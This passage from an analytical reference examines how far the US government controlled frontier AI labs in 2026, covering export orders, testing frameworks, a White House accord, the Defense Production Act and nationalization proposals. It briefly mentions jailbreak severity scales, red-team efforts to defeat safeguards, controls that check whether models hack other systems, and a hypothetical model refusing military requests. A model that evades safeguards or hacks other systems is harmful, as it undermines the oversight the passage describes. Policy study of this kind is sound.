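The last of these is the weakest, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The order's breadth is harder to defend. A regulation about military intelligence in certain countries is a poor basis for stopping a Canadian lawyer from using Fable. Distillation does not justify the breadth either, since Commerce could have limited the number of questions a customer may ask or restricted access from particular countries.

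On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Such challenges are difficult because the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the court had little time to rule while the order was in force.

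Even an unlawful order can control a company that obeys it. Wilful violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. It objected to the process, but supports giving the government power to block unsafe models under a clear and fair law. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. A court ruling would matter more for the next order than for this one, because a lab confident of winning might refuse to comply.

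### The June executive order and testing before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a much softer approach in executive order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The framework has four parts:

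1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
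4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the request in earlier drafts was for 90 days. The final order also disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing for new models.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the administration for then turning to export controls, which it calls the "least answerable instrument". The sudden change was confusing, but the two measures do not conflict in law. The disclaimer applies only to one section of the executive order, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Labs were therefore wrong if they took the order as a promise that no agency would ever require a licence.

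Law firms expected the voluntary framework to have lasting effects. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlighted the institutions the order creates, including the NSA's classified tests. These could give officials their own means of judging the product, which Kettl found many government buyers lacked. But the labs helped shape the framework, since Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach.

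Some models are already tested before release without the new framework. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block a release. Anthropic says it has worked with government partners on such testing for nearly two years. Before launching Fable, it also had the American government, a British government institute and private organisations spend thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. Commerce still ordered the model's withdrawal three days after release. Although the testing gave the government information, it did not assure Anthropic that the government would accept the result.

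In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and of proportionate remedies when testers find a problem. A formal deadline for fixing a flaw would be one such remedy. Sacks's account suggests that officials first asked Anthropic for a fix, but they did so privately and without a published procedure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the request was reasonable.

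### A release limited at the government's request

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos, another developer announced that it was limiting the launch of its next models at the government's request. The models were reportedly OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although Mayer Brown names neither the company nor the models. The developer had shown the government what the models could do, and would first release them to a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the coming weeks.

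This was a request, and no licence order against the developer was reported. But officials made it while Fable was still unavailable, so any lab would have known the possible consequences of refusing. The government affected when most customers could use the models and who could use them first, the same decisions that the supposedly voluntary framework covers. The company might have chosen a gradual launch anyway, as Anthropic had with Mythos. But the company itself attributed the restriction to the government in its statement, and companies do not usually say that officials caused a product delay.

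### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
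- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. It does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or require a particular testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the report goes to the company's board, and nothing in the accord's four layers lets an official stop a release.

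The accord may matter more as a draft of future law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". An earlier set of promises shows that companies can sign many of them without losing control over what they release. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records that 15 companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023 and that Apple later joined them.

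On 4 October, Trump announced a new official body, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee will "aim to" meet to review compliance.

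These deadlines make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its word, for example, whether it hired an auditor on time. They don't establish whether the auditor is any good. The companies also write their own minimum standards, so a lab could meet every deadline with fairly undemanding controls.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic raised the possibility that the government could compel a lab to supply it. The Act, passed in 1950, is best known for letting the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, support production with loans and purchases, and require companies to provide information.

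The Defense Department routinely uses the Act to give military orders priority. Presidents have also used it well outside weapons production. They invoked it in 2001 to keep natural gas flowing to California utilities, in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators, and in 2022 to help baby formula manufacturers obtain ingredients.

Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) applied the Act's information power to AI. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests, but it did not let officials veto a release. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*).

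An agency could probably use the Act to buy access to a model that a lab already sells, and to have its requests served first when computing power is short. Forcing a lab to supply a version without safeguards would be harder. The regulations on priority orders allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. A lab would argue that its usage limits are among its regular terms, and that a model retrained to stop refusing requests is a different product. The government could reply that it wrote those regulations and can change them.

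The Act is much less suited to keeping a model off the market. The priority power makes a company serve the government first but does not stop it from serving others. The allocation power could restrict civilian sales, but only under narrow conditions. Export controls are the quicker tool for an official worried about a dangerous release.

### When a voluntary commitment counts as political control

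A lab may promise the government something it already does, or would have done anyway to reassure customers, so a promise alone does not show political control. It helps to know whether officials changed what the lab was going to do and whether they could impose serious consequences if it broke the promise.

Anthropic's June commitments largely meet this test. The company made them while Commerce was blocking its best models, and Commerce could require a licence again. Some extended earlier cooperation, as Anthropic points out, so the order cannot explain all of them. But Anthropic offered computing power and dedicated staff when refusing to cooperate could have kept Fable off the market, so that offer is hard to regard as entirely voluntary.

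The limit on GPT-5.6 meets the test for one launch. The accord largely fails it at present, because its text is close to what a cautious lab might write for itself and its auditors work for the companies. That could change if the task force began asking to see the audits, or if agencies refused to buy from a company that missed its deadlines. Either step could make the accord stronger evidence of political control, even if its wording stayed the same.

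Voluntary arrangements also give the labs influence over government. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The scale would score each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Governments have no agreed standard for when to act, and they may well adopt this one. If they did, the companies would have helped write the test for restricting their own products, much as contractors in the older case studies helped write government's requirements.

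### The part played by cloud providers

Amazon was already Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and reseller when Amazon researchers wrote the report that led to the order. Officials therefore learned about the problem from a private company with a close commercial interest in Anthropic. That interest gave Amazon reasons to complain, but also a reason to stay quiet, since it could not resell Fable while the model was unavailable.

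Cloud providers can also determine whether an order works. Anthropic had to make Fable unavailable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as well as its own, and Greenberg Traurig warned customers to check whether other services were still sending requests to the suspended models. An order addressed only to Amazon and Google could affect nearly half of Anthropic's business, because so many of its sales go through them, and could also reach several labs at once.

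The cloud providers' position is uncertain. For more than a decade they have relied on Commerce's opinions that remote use of software is not an export. Mayer Brown warns that if the reasoning in the Anthropic letter became general policy, any company selling AI through the cloud could need licences for foreign customers and foreign staff. The September accord does little to clarify this. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, so Google is the only one of the three large cloud providers to have made the commitments.

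### Ranking the instruments

The table ranks the instruments by how much control they give government over a lab's decisions about its models. Legal force counts most, followed by evidence that an instrument has changed a release.

| Rank | Instrument | Binding? | Who can enforce it | Decision it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export licence order | Yes | Commerce, with civil and criminal penalties | Who may use a model and, in practice, whether the lab can offer it | Until Commerce lifts it or a court strikes it down (18 days for Fable) |
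| 2 | Defense Production Act order | Yes | The president and agencies acting for him | Which orders to accept and fill first, and what to report | Until the government withdraws it or the power behind it expires |
| 3 | Request to limit the GPT-5.6 launch | No | Nobody directly, though Commerce could threaten a licence order | Who gets the models first, and when others do | A few weeks, by the company's estimate |
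| 4 | Anthropic's June commitments | Apparently not | Nobody directly, though Commerce could require a licence again | Safeguards, early access for testers, and resources for joint research | No stated end |
| 5 | June executive order's framework | Not on developers | Nobody can make a lab take part | Timing of release and choice of early partners | Until a president revokes the order |
| 6 | CAISI testing | Only as far as the company agrees | CAISI cannot block a release | What the government knows about a model before release | As long as the company takes part |
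| 7 | White House accord and its deadlines | No | Company boards, advised by auditors the companies hire | Internal controls and audits | No stated end, with first deadlines in December and January |

The order of second and third place is debatable. The Defense Production Act has more legal force than a request, but in AI the government has used it only to require reports, while the request reportedly delayed a major product. Giving more weight to results than to legal powers would reverse their order.

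Ranking the measures by duration would give a very different result. The licence order was the strongest measure, but it was hard for the government to maintain because a long ban on a leading model could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. The softer arrangements have few drawbacks for officials and can continue for years.

The third and fourth instruments depend heavily on the first. If a court decided that using a model remotely is not an export, a lab would risk much less by refusing the next request to limit a launch. If the Remote Access Security Act became law, the lab would have considerably more reason to comply.

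## How public the labs are now, and how public they could become

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from offering two models, although the government owned none of the company and supplied very little of its revenue. A single label such as "private" or "quasi-public" hides that combination, so it is clearer to record ownership, revenue and control separately, and then compare the labs with older organisations that government funds or regulates.

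### Scoring four organisations

The scores below are this reference's own illustration, not a published index. They record three values between 0 and 1: government's share of the equity, government's share of revenue, and the share of eight decisions that government controls. Each decision scores

- 0 if the organisation decides for itself, subject only to laws that bind businesses in general
- 0.5 if government can set conditions, cause a delay, or decide for part of the business
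- 1 if government decides, or can refuse permission, for most of the business.

The table scores Anthropic and OpenAI as they stood in early December 2026. It compares them with the Aerospace Corporation, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that advises the Air Force, as it was in the mid-1990s, and with a typical privately owned electric utility. For Aerospace and the utility, "compute" means their main equipment, and "release" means publishing results or starting and ending a service.

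| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Aerospace | Electric utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Release | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Staff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Security | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Research agenda | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Compute | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Price | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total out of 8** | **2** | **2.5** | **6.5** | **3.5** |

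Anthropic and OpenAI each get half a point for customers and half a point for release. The Commerce Department interrupted the sale of Anthropic's models, and Ziady reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI's own statement implied less government control, because OpenAI mentioned only disclosing the partners to officials.

The half points for staff and security come from classified work. OpenAI's are less certain because it is unclear whether the company holds its own facility clearance. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that visa decisions could affect its employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that cites Politico. This warning does not raise the score because it is not evidence that officials have made such decisions.

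The two labs differ only over who decides how their models may be used. OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon choose any lawful use, while Anthropic kept its two bans and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

Neither lab scores anything for research agenda, compute or price. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, but the company made that choice itself. Its computing power comes from private suppliers. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times, the company has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business alone, under terms that run into 2029.

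Some of Aerospace's scores have good support. Its status barred it from serving commercial clients, the Air Force decided what to do with its advice, and Congress capped what the department could spend on such centres. Its scores for release, security, staff and equipment are assumptions about an organisation that does mostly classified work. Of the utility's scores, only the one for price has direct support, from Rainey's description of regulators who approve rates. The others are assumptions about a company that must serve everyone in its area and needs approval for large power plants.

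The control values of OpenAI and Anthropic differ by 0.06, which is the effect of one half point. A reader who thinks 18 days off the market deserves a full point for release would raise Anthropic to OpenAI's score. The table is therefore not a good reason to call either lab more public than the other. The gap between the labs and Aerospace is much larger and would remain even if several scores changed by half a point.

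### What happens when the values are averaged

The next table adds the revenue and equity values. OpenAI has published no figure for government revenue, so the table uses Anthropic's upper limit of 1% for both companies. The utility's 5% is a guess at the share of its revenue that comes from supplying electricity to public buildings. The last row shows Anthropic if government received half its equity as non-voting stock.

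| Organisation | Equity | Revenue | Control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 0 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Electric utility | 0 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Anthropic with a 50% non-voting public stake | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The non-voting stake would give the public half of Anthropic's profits, but officials would have no more say over the next model than they have today. Government would still control more of the utility's decisions than of Anthropic's, even though the stake would move Anthropic's average score from well below the utility's to well above it.

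The result depends on how much weight equity gets. If revenue and control each have a weight of 1 and equity has a weight of *w*, Anthropic with the public stake ranks above the utility when

0.5*w* + 0.01 + 0.25 > 0.05 + 0.44

which means whenever *w* is greater than about 0.46. Someone who thinks equity matters half as much as control would just put Anthropic first, and someone who thinks it matters a third as much would put the utility first. Nothing in dimensional theory settles which of them is right.

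A golden share makes the problem worse. It carries a veto over certain decisions but may be worth almost nothing. Kim notes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates want governments to hold golden shares for emergencies, while others want to distribute profits through non-voting shares. If a golden share gave government a full veto over Anthropic's releases, the company's average would rise only from 0.09 to 0.11. The non-voting stake would raise it to 0.25 without giving government any veto.

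How the items within the control value are weighted also matters. Price accounts for a large part of the utility's score, but few people who worry about frontier AI worry about its price. Without price, the utility and OpenAI each score 2.5 out of 7, and giving OpenAI a full point for release would put it ahead.

Aerospace poses a different problem because it is a nonprofit and has no shareholders. Its equity value could be recorded as 0 or treated as missing. Leaving it out would raise the average from 0.59 to 0.89 without any change in Aerospace itself. Reporting the three values separately gives readers more information than any average and lets them see what each value is based on.

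### One lab in three stages

Suppose a hypothetical lab has only private shareholders and begins with annual revenue of $20 billion.

**Buying**

Federal agencies spend $400 million a year on the lab's models under a contract that allows any lawful use. The contract counts for half a point of government control over uses. Export law already gives the Commerce Department some power over customers and release, which adds half a point for each. The government's control score is therefore 1.5 out of 8.

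**Cleared integration.** An intelligence agency asks for a classified version of the lab's model. The lab obtains a facility clearance, and some managers and engineers need personal clearances. Because the classified and commercial versions share most of their weights, the agency insists that its security rules apply wherever the lab stores them. The agency also specifies part of the lab's research. Staff and research agenda gain half a point each and security gains a full point, which brings the total to 3.5.

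In the "directed release and compute" scenario, Congress requires a licence for each new model after a serious cyberattack. The licence specifies who may use the model, and a federal office divides the lab's data-centre capacity between public and private work. Customers, release and compute then each score 1, and the total across all dimensions reaches 5.5.

| | Buying | Cleared integration | Directed release and compute |
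|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Paid by government | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Equity value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue value | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Control value | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

In the last stage, the share of revenue that comes from government falls because private sales grow faster than public ones, but government's control rises sharply. The final average equals, to two decimal places, that of Anthropic with a non-voting public stake, even though government could forbid any release in the last stage and its shares in Anthropic would give it no power to do so.

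The last stage would need legislation, which looks difficult to pass. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a licensing law, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin favours strong rules but expects this to be hard. Measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection might pass more easily, and officials would learn more about a lab from them without being able to run it.

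### What the private owners would still hold

At the end of the third stage, the owners would still receive the profits, but they would also bear the cost of officials' decisions. If a licence arrived three months late for a model that produced half the lab's $100 billion annual revenue, the lab could lose $12.5 billion in sales, and government would owe it nothing unless the law provided for compensation. Aerospace had no shareholders to bear such a loss.

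The owners could appoint the directors, subject to the clearance rules for a few senior posts. They could sell the company to an American buyer, although a sale to a foreign buyer would trigger a review of ownership and influence. They could also close it, because no general rule obliges investors to keep funding a company they no longer want, though officials might try to buy the lab or lend it money before it shut.

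These are substantial rights, and it would be accurate to call the hypothetical lab "privately owned". Calling it just "private" would mislead, because most people would take that to mean that the company decides what to sell, to whom and when. A fair description would be "privately owned, with government in control of release, customers and computing power". In Dahl and Lindblom's account, the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors were in a similar position.

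The staff would control whether they work on the next model. Neither the owners nor the government could take over that decision, because researchers can resign and a licence does not oblige anyone to invent a new model.

### Soft nationalization

In 2024, Cheng and Katzke gave the name "soft nationalization" to a gradual increase in government control over private labs through many separate measures. They described 13 groups of measures, from reporting requirements and customer checks to government directors, control of computing power and outright purchase of labs. They expected the government to use more of these measures as its national security concerns grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

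Their argument has three main parts. American officials generally believe that private competition produced the country's lead in AI and would hesitate to damage it. Taking over companies this large, some of them tightly integrated into even larger ones, would face enormous legal and practical obstacles. The government can also get the specific controls it wants, such as over cyber capabilities and foreign access, without owning a lab. Even in the most extreme of their three scenarios, the government buys one dangerous biotechnology startup and pays its shareholders.

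Much of what happened in 2026 fits the thesis. Officials used contracts, clearances, export controls and requests for early access, and they took no shares in a lab. But this is weak evidence, because the thesis covers everything from ordinary regulation to ownership, so almost any new measure would fit it. A harder test is whether control accumulates, and the record on that is mixed. Commerce lifted its order after 18 days, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ended with the department buying less from the company, not directing more of its work. However, Anthropic's promises of early access and joint research outlasted the order, which is the kind of lasting effect the thesis predicts.

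The argument about obstacles also weakens as officials become more frightened. If a president and Congress believed that a model threatened the country's survival, its owner's market value and the difficulty of drafting a statute might not stop them. Cheng and Katzke accept that full nationalization could follow in some circumstances. Their forecast therefore suits a period of moderate concern better than a catastrophe.

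### Visibility, permission and integration

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, describes government control of the labs as growing in stages. The government first learns what the labs are doing through reports and tests. It then requires permission for some training and releases. Finally, it integrates the labs into its own operations through classified development, priority access to chips and power, and dependence on defence contracts. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs.

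The essay names four events that could speed this up: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, an important training run that officials learn about too late, heavy military reliance on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The most likely outcome, according to the essay, resembles the defence industry, with private owners and mandatory reporting. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which the essay interprets as contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

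Events have not followed the sequence closely. Agencies were using Claude in classified work from 2024, well before anyone demanded that labs get permission for a release, and the reporting and testing that the sequence puts first were still largely voluntary in December 2026. Visibility, permission and integration are useful names for three kinds of control, but they don't have to come in that order.

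The essay also predicted that the confusion over Fable would produce more formal powers. Ya Libnan reports that there were no new laws by early December, although Amodei was asking Congress to let the government block training runs and releases. Commerce did halt one deployment for more than two weeks, so Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* goes too far in saying that no American authority has the power to do so. It is right that Congress never created a body for that purpose, and that Commerce had to adapt an export law.

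According to The Cairo Review, Beijing already steers China's private labs through model registration, procurement, data rules and the allocation of computing power, so it has less reason to seize them. Under the core approach, a Chinese lab with private shareholders is as private as Anthropic, but a profile of its decisions would probably look very different.

### Making the labs public agencies

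Others want government to own the labs. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose splitting each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would operate like public water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Schneier and Sanders cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as evidence that governments can do this work.

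Their proposal depends on the companies failing financially, and so far Anthropic has not. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, down from a loss of $2.14 billion a year earlier. Investors readily bought its shares in November. The company could still collapse later, given how much computing power it has promised to buy.

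Public ownership would at least settle who receives the profits, and it would give Congress a clearer right to set the purpose of the research. It would not guarantee competent oversight, as Kettl's account of the government's own nuclear weapons plants suggests. Schneier and Sanders also want to bring pay into line with the civil service, whose pay Bell's panel blamed in 1962 for driving scientists out of government. Some AI researchers are already rich and might stay for the mission. Others could move to one of several private employers, unless those had also failed.

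Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues for nationalization without waiting for a market failure. It compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such demands as a recurring response to new technology. That is a fair account of the history, but it does not show that the demand is wrong this time, because governments have chosen to control some technologies, including nuclear weapons.

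### When government depends on the lab

Most of these writers assume that closer ties increase government's power over the labs, but the literature on the contract state also gives reasons to expect the opposite.

The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. This is a sign of government control on the profile, because the engineers presumably need clearances and work on tasks the agency chooses. Bell's panel would have asked whether the agency could do those tasks without the engineers. If it could not, the agency would have the formal right to decide but would rely on the company to explain what was possible.

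Public shareholdings could deepen the dependence. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* warns that a government with shares in a lab would have a direct financial reason to rescue it, as governments rescued banks in 2008. It also reports that OpenAI had lobbied the White House for grants, loans and loan guarantees for the industry while Altman was publicly rejecting bailouts. Senator Sanders's plan would give the public votes and board seats along with its shares, so officials would have more say before a crisis, but they would also have more to lose by letting the company fail.

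*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, describes a scenario in which government coercion might go wrong. The government first forces a lab to hand over an existing model, which competitors overtake within months. It then demands the newest one and finds that the model's training makes it refuse some military requests. After a legal fight, the lab has to retrain it. A few senior researchers resign, projects slow down, and investors begin to worry about political interference. The lab can no longer raise enough money for the computing power it has promised to buy, so the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats, but by then the best models come from elsewhere.

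Only the opening of this thought experiment resembles anything that has happened. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the quarter after the export order, according to Mowshowitz, which does not suggest a company in decline. But the most important part of the scenario remains untested, because the government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model against its researchers' wishes.

jhallard also explains why the staff's power may not last. If AI systems take over much of the research, a lab might depend on 15 executives instead of 200 specialists, and government has long experience of managing executives. On that view officials would gain control most cheaply by waiting.

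There is also evidence that the labs do not already have government in their power. The Pentagon largely replaced Claude within months because other labs were willing to supply models. It therefore depended only modestly on any one company, though it remained just as dependent on the small group of companies that can build such models.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a version of Nieburg's charge that contractors influence public decisions in their own favour. Amodei's plan would require audits, risk assessments and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop its successor. Ya Libnan reports that Sacks called this "regulatory capture" because large labs can afford the fixed costs and small firms cannot. The costs probably would fall harder on small firms, but that does not prove that the motive is self-interest, since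 the plan would also let officials block Anthropic's own models. The published record contains no clear case of a lab obtaining a decision that well-informed officials would have refused.

### The same facts under both frameworks

| Event | Dimensional publicness | Contract state |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce suspends Fable and Mythos | Control of release rises, with no change in ownership or revenue | There was no contract, but officials learned of the flaw from a private company |
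| The Pentagon replaces Claude | Anthropic loses government revenue | The department can leave one supplier but still needs the industry |
| Anthropic's engineers work inside the NSA | Some control over staff and research | The agency may be unable to do the work alone |
| Labs draft a common scale for jailbreaks | No change, because government gains no power | Suppliers help to write the standard for judging their own products |

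Dimensional theory describes the export order better than the contract state framework does. Writers on the contract state mostly studied organisations that depended on public money, such as Aerospace, so a company that earns almost nothing from government falls outside their usual cases. A dimensional profile can record, decision by decision, a power that officials hold over such a company.

The score does not show whether officials can use the power well. Suppose two governments can each veto model releases. One employs 200 people who can test a model independently, and the other reads a summary written by the lab. Both score 1 for release. The contract-state literature rightly treats this difference as the main question, because the lab's summary will effectively decide most cases in the second country.

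A few extra entries would fix much of this. An assessor could record how long an agency would need to replace a lab, how many officials can evaluate a model without the company's help, and who drafted the standard they apply. These entries should stay separate from the control score, because a government can both control a lab and depend on it. Subtracting one from the other would make a strained mutual dependence look like no relationship.

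### Control without public benefit

A high control score would not show that a lab served the public. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* notes that in the early summer of 2026, partners with government approval got GPT-5.6 while ordinary customers waited. Most people probably gained if the delay prevented serious cyberattacks, but not if it mainly gave selected organisations a head start, and the control score is the same in both cases.

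Officials may also want something different from most citizens. Moulton's approach allows opinion polls as one guide to public outcomes, and Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. CoinGape reports that President Trump has rejected calls to slow development, citing competition with China. If his administration gained full control of a lab and used it to speed up research, the lab would be highly public by the dimensional measure while doing what most respondents opposed. His supporters could answer that an elected president's policy itself expresses the public interest. A score for political control doesn't show whether the poll or the policy better represents that interest.

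Private control does not guarantee that a lab will serve the public either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Citizens do not elect the directors, who have a great deal of discretion in striking that balance. To judge whether the company kept to its purpose, an assessor would have to look at what its models did, who could use them and who was harmed, regardless of how many of its decisions government controlled.
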